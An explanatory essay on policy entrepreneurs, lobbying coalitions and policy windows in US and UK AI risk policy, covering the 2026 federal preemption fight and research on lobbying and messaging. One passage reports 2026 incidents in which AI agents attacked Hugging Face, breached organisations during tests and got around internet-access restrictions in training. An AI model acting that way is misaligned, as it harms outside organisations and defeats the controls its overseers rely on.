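# Policy entrepreneurs and coalitions in AI risk policy: gaining access to government and weighing the costs of alliance

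## What policy entrepreneurs and coalitions do in AI policy

Policy entrepreneurs are people or small groups who invest their own time, reputation and money to get government to adopt a particular policy. In AI policy, many work on AI risk, which here means the risk of large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. They seldom have the votes or money to succeed alone, so they need a hearing from the people who make or draft decisions, and they usually need allies.

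Events in Washington in the summer of 2026 show why both matter. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required the largest frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent checks twice a year. AI safety groups ask for rules of this kind. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but he thought Congress should not pass it as written, and most of the AI safety community opposed it, because it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. One AI safety group, Americans for Responsible Innovation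 (ARI), bought advertisements in Trahan's home state. Unions and civil rights organisations also fought the draft, mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The House never voted on it. On 23 July the same members introduced a narrower bill instead (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

### Entrepreneurs, lobbyists, advisers and activists

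The political scientist John Kingdon, who popularised the term "policy entrepreneur" in the 1980s, defined policy entrepreneurs as people inside or outside government who invest their own resources in the hope of a later return. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, adds that they know evidence alone does not get a policy adopted, and that someone has to frame the problem.

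The nonprofit Fathom is an example of a policy entrepreneur. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from the group recounts how he and his colleagues devised the "independent verification organisation", a private body that checks whether an AI company's safety measures are adequate. By his account, the idea was then taken up in state bills, studies and pilots from California to Connecticut. He has an interest in presenting it as a success, but the June draft did include independent verification organisations, under that name, and a federal office to license them.

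Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, did the same kind of work from inside government, but his bill failed. The 2026 bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee passed it without dissent. Then the White House, also under Republican control, wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it went no further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it. The definition of policy entrepreneurship applies whether or not someone is promoting safety rules, so it also covers Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, one writer's proposal for a federal law to override state AI regulation.

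A lobbyist represents somebody else's interest, for pay, on whatever bill happens to touch it. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, and speaks for its member companies in Washington. If the members' interests changed, so would his brief. (US law also uses "lobbyist" for people who must register their contacts with officials, and an entrepreneur's staff may include some.)

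An expert adviser tells decision makers what a policy would do. Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI, pointed out that the June draft's whistleblower clause protected only people who report a breach of federal law, so it would not cover an employee who reports something dangerous but legal. He also found no clear consequence for a company whose auditor judged its precautions inadequate. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both problems. Advisers easily become policy entrepreneurs, and Bullock already urges Congress to act in the title of his piece.

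Activists use public pressure. PauseAI organises protests calling for a halt to developing more advanced AI, and in 2025 Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* contrasts these tactics with the "inside game" the AI safety movement has mostly played through jobs in laboratories, think tanks and government. The four roles describe what someone is doing at a given moment, so one organisation can fill several. ARI, for example, has issued policy analysis and bought advertisements against the same bill.

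### Access and influence

Access is the ability to get a hearing from, or work beside, people who make or draft decisions. Influence is changing some part of a decision from what it would have been without you. People in politics often offer access as proof of influence, because it is easier to show that a meeting took place than to show what would have been decided without it.

The trade group CCIA had access to government in Connecticut in 2026 but did not stop a broad AI bill it opposed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA spoke against the bill at a committee hearing in March and in May asked the governor to veto it. The governor signed it, though CCIA may have softened a clause along the way.

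People can also influence a federal bill without access to Congress. Bullock notes that parts of the June draft repeat California's frontier AI law, SB 53, almost word for word, so whoever shaped the California text also shaped the federal one, whether or not they ever met Obernolte or Trahan. Copied language is about the best evidence of influence that an outsider can find, and much better than proof of a meeting with a senator.

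Advocates can be on the winning side of a policy fight without having had much influence on the result. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as many AI safety advocates had wanted. The post *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, by a writer who worries chiefly about catastrophic risk, concludes that concern about such risk had almost nothing to do with the opposition that defeated the moratorium.

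Safety groups probably had some influence on the fate of the June 2026 draft, but nobody outside the sponsors' offices can say with confidence how much. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill that replaced it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI judged that the sponsors had met some of its concerns, though the new bill's override of state laws had no expiry date, while the draft's would have lapsed after three years. Some in industry and some members of Congress also opposed the draft, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected it to fail as a result.

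Access matters because it is scarce and somebody usually controls it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) reviews research on "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that fix both how people define an issue and who gets institutional access to it. How officials define an issue affects whom they consult. Officials who think of AI as a matter of industrial competitiveness will naturally call in companies and investors, while those who think of it as a danger to children will call in parents.

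### Letters and coalitions

A sign-on letter is the least demanding form of alliance. One organisation drafts a text, others add their names, and none of them takes on any further obligation to the rest. On 18 June 2026 the campaign group Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups sent congressional leaders a letter opposing the Great American AI Act (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). The copy that Check My Ads published lists the AI Now Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, Arts North Carolina and Baltimore Clayworks among the signers. A congressional aide can learn from such a list how widely people dislike a bill, but little about what any signer would do about it. Who signs can matter more than how many do. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* publicised another letter, from state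 legislators of both parties in 42 states, whom members of Congress know from home.

A lobbying coalition is a set of organisations that openly coordinate to win or stop a particular decision, sharing the work until the decision is made. For example, Encode, an AI safety group, announced a petition campaign among Massachusetts voters run by civil society, technology policy and voter engagement groups. Coordinating like this takes more effort than signing a statement, because partners have to agree on what to ask for and what they would settle for.

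An advocacy coalition is looser than a lobbying coalition and lasts longer. Political scientists use the term for people in and out of government, including officials, researchers, journalists and campaigners, who share beliefs about policy and work together over years, often without a formal agreement. These shared beliefs hold the coalition together, whereas members of a lobbying coalition need only agree on a demand.

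*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) roughly maps the beliefs in this field by comparing three manifesto-style texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity; one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that technology solves every material problem and that regulators stand in the way; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which puts marginalised communities first and claims a right to refuse harmful systems. Three texts cannot show who coordinates with whom, but they show how far apart the starting points are. That distance makes the alliance described in Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* odd. Child-safety groups, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and the left-wing senator Bernie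 Sanders all opposed a blanket moratorium on state AI rules. By the definitions above, this shared opposition makes them a lobbying coalition at most.

### The rules in Washington and London

A bill in the US House goes first to one or more committees, whose chairs largely decide whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills never leave committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was sent to two committees the day it was introduced in July and had not moved further by September. Chairs guard this power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, and its sponsors must start again.

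In the Senate, opponents can block a final vote on most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic seats in the Senate, so the party would still need at least four Republican votes. The president can veto a bill that passes, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The main exception to the 60-vote rule is budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures that needs only a simple majority. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium tried to put it in a budget bill for this reason. Lawmakers also attach proposals to bills that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, especially the annual defence authorisation.

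Preemption means a federal rule overrides state laws. Suppose Congress gave AI companies 15 days to report a serious incident and a state required a report within three days. Under full preemption (a "ceiling"), the state rule is void. Under "floor preemption", it stands because it is stricter, and only weaker state rules are void. The choice matters in AI policy because California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws while Congress has not. In November 2026, Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act as a floor.

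A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give money to candidates. The best known in AI policy is Leading the Future, a network that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was the author of New York's frontier safety law, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

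In the United Kingdom, the way to influence AI policy is through ministers. A government with a Commons majority controls most of the timetable and can usually pass what it introduces, so advocates compete for influence earlier, when ministers choose which bills to introduce. Civil servants draft the options, and special advisers, political appointees who serve a particular minister, have a large say in which ones get attention. Public support alone does not make a bill a priority. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites polling in which 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, yet the government's AI bill has stalled. Ministers can also act without a bill. They set up the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, without a statute, and Transformer counts it among the successes of the inside game. But a later minister could close it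 just as easily.

### The camps and what they want

AI safety groups such as ARI and Encode want binding duties on frontier developers to prevent catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Some go further, such as MIRI, which wants an international halt or very strict limits. In public, these groups often argue on other grounds. ARI's briefing against the June draft, for example, is titled *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026).

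Civil rights and AI ethics groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and DAIR, start from harms that AI systems already cause. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) includes the objection that the June draft left out discrimination in jobs, housing and health care, and wrongful imprisonment through faulty systems. Privacy organisations hold similar views. The director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said in a debate that the organisation wants Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

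Unions want to protect jobs and working conditions, and to keep the state laws that help them do it. The president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, opposed any override of state power over the "development and implementation" of AI, in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Implementation matters more to her members because they encounter AI when their employers install it, which a law about how companies train models does not cover.

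Child-safety groups, such as the Alexander Neville Foundation, want to impose duties on the chatbots and platforms that minors use. Populist conservatives share much of that aim and also defend states' rights. Bannon's *War Room* programme is their loudest outlet, and Republican governors such as Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas have taken up the cause without opposing AI itself. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a letter in which Sanders and fellow governors defend state laws and endorse Trump's vision of American AI dominance.

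Frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, generally prefer one national standard to fifty state ones, but they do not always agree on specific bills. In 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, while xAI supported it and Anthropic came to support it after amendments, according to *SB 1047 our side of the story*, written by a supporter of the bill and published on Astral Codex Ten. Two trade associations, which represent broader memberships, supported the June draft: the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

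Some investors, most prominently Andreessen Horowitz, want few rules of any kind and a federal law that keeps states from writing their own. Commentators call these investors and their allies in the Trump administration the "tech right". Leicht observes in *The devil you know* that AI safety advocates face some of the tech right's most persistent attacks, even though they are perhaps the most pro-technology and least left-wing of its opponents.

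## Choosing the problem, the proposal and the moment

Policy entrepreneurs have to decide which problem to talk about, what to propose and when to push. Most research on those choices starts from John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why people in government took some subjects seriously and ignored others that looked just as pressing.

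### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics develop in largely separate streams, and that policy changes when somebody joins them.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should act on. They tolerate most bad conditions without seeing them this way. A statistic that moves sharply, complaints that an existing programme is failing, or a "focusing event" such as a plane crash may change their minds. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues' *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* similarly describes crises as events that force governments to reassess what they are doing.

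In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities, think tanks and congressional offices draft, criticise and recombine proposals. Most ideas get no further. Those that do tend to be ones that specialists think would work, that fit their values, and that they expect to fit the budget and be accepted by politicians. Getting people used to an idea, which Kingdon called "softening up", can take years.

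The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration, pressure from organised interests, and politicians' sense of the national mood. Politicians reach agreement mostly by bargaining, rather than through the arguments specialists use to persuade each other.

A policy window is a short period in which all three streams can be joined. A change in the problem stream or the political stream usually opens it. Some windows open on a schedule, such as those created by the annual defence authorisation or the start of a new Congress, and others follow an accident. The entrepreneur then presents an existing proposal as the answer to the problem officials are suddenly worried about, and persuades politicians that they would gain by backing it. Because drafting and softening up take longer than a window lasts, entrepreneurs often have their solution first and wait for a problem to attach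 it to. Advocates of urban mass transit, for example, offered it in turn as a remedy for traffic congestion, pollution and the energy shortage.

If Kingdon is right, attention alone will not produce a law, and an issue with a problem and a proposal but no political backing will fade. We should also find that the proposals government adopts during a policy window were already circulating before it opened.

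Critics find the model easier to apply than to test. Nobody has defined how much attention or political will opens a window, so analysts tend to identify windows by what happened afterwards. They can attribute a bill's passage to an open window and a skilled entrepreneur, and its failure to a missing stream or an unskilled entrepreneur. A fair test would require someone to record in advance that a window was open and what should happen next. The claim that proposals come before windows is easier to check because drafts are dated.

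### Whether entrepreneurs make a difference

Michael Mintrom's *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation* (1997) is an early attempt to measure the effect of policy entrepreneurs rather than rely on anecdotes. Mintrom studied the spread of school choice, which lets parents pick a school, in the 48 contiguous US states from 1987 to 1992. He surveyed education policy insiders in each state by mail, and they identified entrepreneurs in 26 states. He then used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a state that has not yet acted will do so in a given year, and how that chance varies with the state's circumstances. After he controlled for rival explanations, the presence and actions of an entrepreneur significantly raised the probability that a legislature would consider school choice and the probability that it would approve the policy. *Policy Networks And Innovation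 Diffusion* (Mintrom and Vergari, 1998), a follow-up using the same kind of model, found that entrepreneurs who were more involved in policy networks were more likely to reach their legislative goals.

The best local evidence comes from New York, where the state had put a moratorium on fracking, a method of drilling for gas. Between 2008 and 2012, 235 cities, towns and villages passed 358 measures of their own, most of them restrictive. Arnold (2021), in *Does Entrepreneurship Work?*, concludes that policy entrepreneurs had a consequential, positive effect on whether a municipality adopted a policy. The effect differed between types of entrepreneur, which she defined by their goals, characteristics and strategies and which ranged from highly engaged activists to concerned citizens who did comparatively little.

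Neither Mintrom nor Arnold could assign entrepreneurs to places at random, and entrepreneurs do not appear at random. For her companion paper, *A threat-centered theory of policy entrepreneurship* (2021), Arnold surveyed the clerks of 1,539 New York municipalities, and 31% replied. Clerks in 71 places named someone who had campaigned locally against fracking, and clerks in 37 named someone who had campaigned for it. She found that active opponents draw people into advocacy. So entrepreneurs appear where a fight has already begun, and a town with a fight over fracking was presumably more likely to pass something even without an entrepreneur. The clerks also answered in 2014, when they already knew how the votes had gone.

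*Wind(ow) of Change* (Frisch-Aviram, Cohen and Beeri, 2020) reviewed 229 articles published between 1984 and 2017 and classified the characteristics and strategies of the policy entrepreneurs in them. Much of the other research in this field has a worse flaw, because studies commonly begin with a policy that passed and work backwards to whoever pushed for it. People who pushed just as hard and lost seldom appear. A list of what successful entrepreneurs did is weak evidence about what works, because the failures may have done the same things.

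Policy entrepreneurs look less effective in the few studies that include failures. Entrepreneurs campaigned in three US states to change the degree requirements for nurses and failed in all three, while a fourth state made the change without an entrepreneur. Several entrepreneurs failed to get the United States to adopt a national drought programme, while Australia adopted one without any. In AI policy, Fathom's verification organisations were included in a federal draft, so historians will probably study Fathom. They should also study Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill failed after the White House intervened. His framing and networking probably explain little of the difference in outcome.

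*Entrepreneurship in the Policy Process* reports one finding about timing from the same review's data. Where the political and policy streams dominate, entrepreneurs concentrate on shaping and implementing policy rather than identifying problems. This describes what they do without showing that it works, but it fits the common-sense view that politicians who are ready to act need a workable text more than another warning.

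### What gets attention

Randomised experiments avoid the selection problem, though they measure smaller outcomes. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions at random. Two versions told a story about AI, two offered expert information with fact sheets, and two, the controls, only described the think tank. Within each pair, one version was about technological competition and the other about ethics. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators.

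Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 100 of 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two approaches as equally effective. Legislators were also as interested in ethics as in economic competition. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), an article for general readers, describes two of the stories, one about growing competition between the US and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match.

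The experiment took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, when many legislators had heard little about AI. Engagement was higher in states that had not yet legislated on AI, and fewer such states remain. More importantly, a click doesn't mean that a legislator will vote for a proposal. In another experiment, phone calls from interest group staff made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill.

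For the public, the most direct evidence comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked highest, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last.

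Forced choices only rank messages against each other, so a message can come last of six and still move people. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded line can also pull down the theme's average. A line about an AI therapist did much to lower the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero, meaning that respondents picked its messages as the most and the least compelling about equally often. The paper's abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", but the results place it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The authors work for organisations that run or advise on campaigns, which gives them an interest in concluding that campaigning on everyday harms is the way forward, though it does not make the data wrong. The test also did not require respondents to sign anything or contact anyone.

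The ranking is still believable, and it agrees with other evidence that Trippenbach and colleagues collected. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment, although 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but such concern is easy to express in a poll. Politicians respond more to salience, meaning how high an issue ranks against everything else the voter cares about, and AI's salience was low.

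### The windows of 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 opened the first wide policy window for AI risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, signed by researchers and company heads, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British government had already brought outside experts into a taskforce on the subject when it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm.

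The window opened mostly among elites. Trippenbach and colleagues report that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through all of these events, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians only 14. In Kingdon's terms, experts in Sweden were doing more than elected politicians to define the problem. The paper also found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, so even the debate among academics was not necessarily about extinction.

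The policy stream was also underdeveloped. Advocates had principles, research agendas and a request to pause, but few had statutory text that a legislature could take up. Governments did what they could without it. They issued a declaration and set up new testing institutes, and President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023.

By February 2025 a change in the political stream had narrowed the window in national capitals. Donald Trump had returned to the White House in January and revoked Biden's order. At the Paris AI Action Summit, Vice President JD Vance told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*). The US AI Safety Institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The people in office and their aims for AI had changed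 since Bletchley, but nobody had shown that the risks had shrunk.

A policy window can close in one place and stay open elsewhere. California enacted SB 53 seven months after the Paris summit, so advocates who treated Paris as the end of the opportunity would have missed the one in California.

The incidents of summer 2026 then gave the problem stream its first cases of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, harming organisations outside the laboratory. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access,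 according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The message test of October 2025 predates these incidents. Loss of control may now seem less abstract to people, so the test is worth repeating before anyone relies on its ranking today.

The dates also support Kingdon's claim that proposals are developed before policy windows open. The FRONTIER Act came a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but its longer predecessor, which borrowed from California's law, dates from June. The attack therefore cannot have produced the proposal, and at most gave other members a reason to read it.

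The Democratic victories in November made the political stream even more favorable because they change who chairs the committees, though the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto still limit what can pass. The window could also close early. Kingdon observed that this happens when people feel somebody has dealt with the problem, whether or not anyone has. OpenAI's decision to pause training after the September incident may have been sensible, but officials who want a reason to wait can point to it.

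### How an issue acquires a party label

When neither party can pass a bill alone, a policy window depends on politicians from both, so policy entrepreneurs in Washington have reason to care whether AI safety becomes identified with one party. Jacobson and colleagues studied how this happens in state legislatures. They began surveying legislators in December 2021 and received 129 replies from 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. They also traced four episodes in which states regulated AI between 2019 and 2022.

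At that time the two parties agreed on much about AI. Of the legislators who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between parties. Some 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But the parties disagreed on specifics. Formal regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits.

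In Idaho, a policy entrepreneur got around such a division. In 2019 Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on the algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could carry racial bias. Another legislator denied that this was happening, and a witness for the state's defence lawyers called the bill a solution in search of a problem. Chaney then argued instead that nobody could see inside the "black box", and the legislature dropped the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The remaining bill, which required the tools to be open to public inspection, passed unanimously. Chaney also had a powerful ally in the trade association for bail insurers, whose business the algorithms threatened and which helped draft the bill.

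The researchers use cases like this to identify four things that can set off a partisan reaction: how advocates define the problem, what policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into. In Illinois, the tool made the difference. A 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews won support from both parties, while a 2021 amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race drew a bloc of Republican opposition. In Colorado, two bills differed in their policy area and witnesses. A 2021 bill on insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics spoke for a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing, only two witnesses spoke against it, and some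 Republicans voted for it.

Jacobson and colleagues call the underlying strategy "subsystem shopping". Because AI touches so many fields, an entrepreneur can attach it to one where the parties are not already fighting. The Colorado sponsors did this by arguing about schools as well as police. The study covers only bills that passed, so it doesn't measure how often the strategy fails. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that the parties may agree early on without sharing a goal. Republicans may accept a notice requirement because it wards off stronger regulation, and Democrats because they expect to build on it.

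That warning applies to transparency rules for frontier developers, because votes for them are poor evidence that stricter rules could pass. A requirement to publish safety plans and report incidents resembles the light measures that both parties accepted in Idaho and Illinois. Mandatory audits with penalties, or a licence to train large models, would look more like formal regulation, on which the parties had already split in 2021.

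AI policy is now partly partisan. According to Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, the states most active in introducing AI bills are mainly Democratic-leaning states with young populations and rich states with Democratic governors. The gap among the public is modest. In a poll cited in Penta's *Both parties agree on AI, just not why*, Democrats and Republicans are 12 points apart on requiring a safety review before companies release new models. Some Republicans, such as Fiefia and Governor Sanders, also favour state AI rules while remaining in their party's mainstream. Loss of control over AI has the advantage of being a new problem that neither party is associated with, but it could quickly lose that advantage if one party campaigns on it.

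### Signs of bad timing

An entrepreneur can often tell before spending much money that the moment is wrong. The clearest sign is that the proposal has no sponsor. The 2023 pause letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves, and it drew enormous attention, but no government took it up. British advocates of an independent AI regulator have had overwhelming support in polls, but no minister has been willing to give the bill priority. Unless a named legislator or minister will put the proposal forward and give up something else on their list for it, more publicity is unlikely to help, and the time is better spent on softening up.

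Advocates can also have the attention of willing politicians but no proposal ready to give them. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened a series of forums on AI with company heads, researchers and critics. The following May he and three colleagues published a roadmap that left the drafting to committees, and Congress passed no frontier safety law before the political climate changed. It takes months to write definitions, thresholds and enforcement clauses and to find out who objects to them. Groups that do this while nobody is interested can use the text later, as happened when the 2026 federal draft reused California's wording.

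A message can succeed but win support for a different remedy from the one the campaign wants, and this is the hardest problem to notice. Stories about children and chatbots make people want rules on chatbots for children, which may do nothing about how a company trains or tests its most capable model. Jobs pose a similar difficulty. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will also create demand for broader safeguards. It might, but their test did not ask respondents which policy they wanted after reading each message. A campaign can ask a few legislative aides to read its message and describe the bill they would write in response.

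## Getting a hearing from outside government

Officials give outsiders a hearing mainly because they are short of time and knowledge. A British MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their week on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez briefs parliamentarians for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

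A researcher then at the Center for AI Safety, who uses the pseudonym Orpheus, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus and hath recount in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that many staffers had a long list of other priorities and were eager to meet anyone who could explain what a large language model is.

AI companies also offer this help and have more people to provide it. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported in 2024 that Congress was hearing mostly from lobbyists tied to the industry. By one advocate's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon alone employed 299 federal lobbyists that year.

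### Why lobbyists spend their time on allies

Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which looks like a waste. Hall and Deardorff (2006) wrote *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* to explain this behavior, because the two leading theories of lobbying could not.

One of those theories treats lobbying as exchange. An interest group gives a legislator something useful, usually campaign money, and gets votes in return. If that were right, groups would give most to undecided legislators, but they don't. The sums also seem too small to buy votes. Stratmann, whose work Hall and Deardorff discuss, estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill with only $180 in extra contributions. The theory also doesn't explain why legislators meet with think tanks that have neither money nor voters to offer.

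The other theory treats lobbying as persuasion. Lobbyists know things that legislators don't, such as how voters at home would react to a bill, and use that knowledge to change legislators' minds. If so, lobbyists should again give the most attention to undecided legislators. Some defenders of the theory reply that groups lobby their allies to stop the other side from winning them over, but this would explain why groups lobby wavering allies, not why they lobby the most committed ones.

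Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying is mostly a legislative subsidy. The lobbyist gives a sympathetic office research, political intelligence (such as who is likely to vote which way) and labour. This helps the office do more of what it already wanted to do, but doesn't change the legislator's preferences.

Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a month and spends ten of them on AI. A lobbyist provides help worth another ten hours. In the simplest version of the model, the office spreads the gain across all its issues in proportion to the time it already spends on each, so its work on AI rises by only one hour. In an office that already spent 60 hours on AI, the same help would add six. The lobbyist therefore gets more work on AI by helping the stronger ally.

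Hall and Deardorff think a matching grant is a closer comparison, because the lobbyist's help usually achieves little unless the office works too. Staff have to check a draft amendment, and the legislator has to propose it and find votes for it. With the lobbyist's help, each hour the office spends on AI achieves more, which gives it a reason to take time from other subjects.

The theory predicts that groups will not lobby their opponents, will seldom lobby uncommitted legislators, and will favour allies who can get the most done, such as leaders of the relevant committee. It also predicts that public interest groups will get meetings if their research is useful. Other research finds that lobbyists also approach uncommitted legislators, so subsidy is only part of what they do.

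The theory is harder to apply to AI risk, because it assumes that some legislators already share the group's goal. In 2023 and 2024 few legislators had any view on loss of control, so advocates had to find or create allies before they could help any. PauseAI's British branch reached the point of helping allies in December 2025. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, it helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety, sent all MPs a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches.

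### How to run a briefing

An outsider can start with the offices that could act on the demand. For a bill in the US House, these are the members and staff of the committees that would consider it, especially the chairs. For a decision by a British minister, it is the minister's department. But many others want to see these people too, and a busy chair may do less than an interested junior member. Orpheus found that about 10% of the congressional offices he met were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in somebody else's. An outsider can't easily tell in advance which offices those are, so it makes sense to search widely first, then concentrate on the few that respond.

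The next step is to ask for a short meeting. Orpheus sent a brief email to staff who worked on technology policy, saying where he worked and that he was preparing a response to a government request for comments on AI. ControlAI offers parliamentarians 45-minute meetings. García Martínez first looked for people with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and writing to parliamentarians cold worked better than she expected. She kept writing to those who didn't answer, and some thanked her for it. An introduction from a colleague usually gets a warmer reception, so she asks for one at the end of each meeting. But introductions tend to lead to people who think like a campaign's existing supporters, so a campaign that relies on them may never learn what everyone else thinks.

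Whether to meet the legislator or the staff depends on what you want. In Congress, a newcomer will mostly meet legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below the chief of staff and the legislative director. They are often the right people for detailed work on a bill, and some become lasting contacts, but a public endorsement has to come from the politician. In García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, only 14 of 140 introductory briefings were with staff alone. She still recommends staff meetings for trying out new arguments, because staff ask more questions and say when they don't understand.

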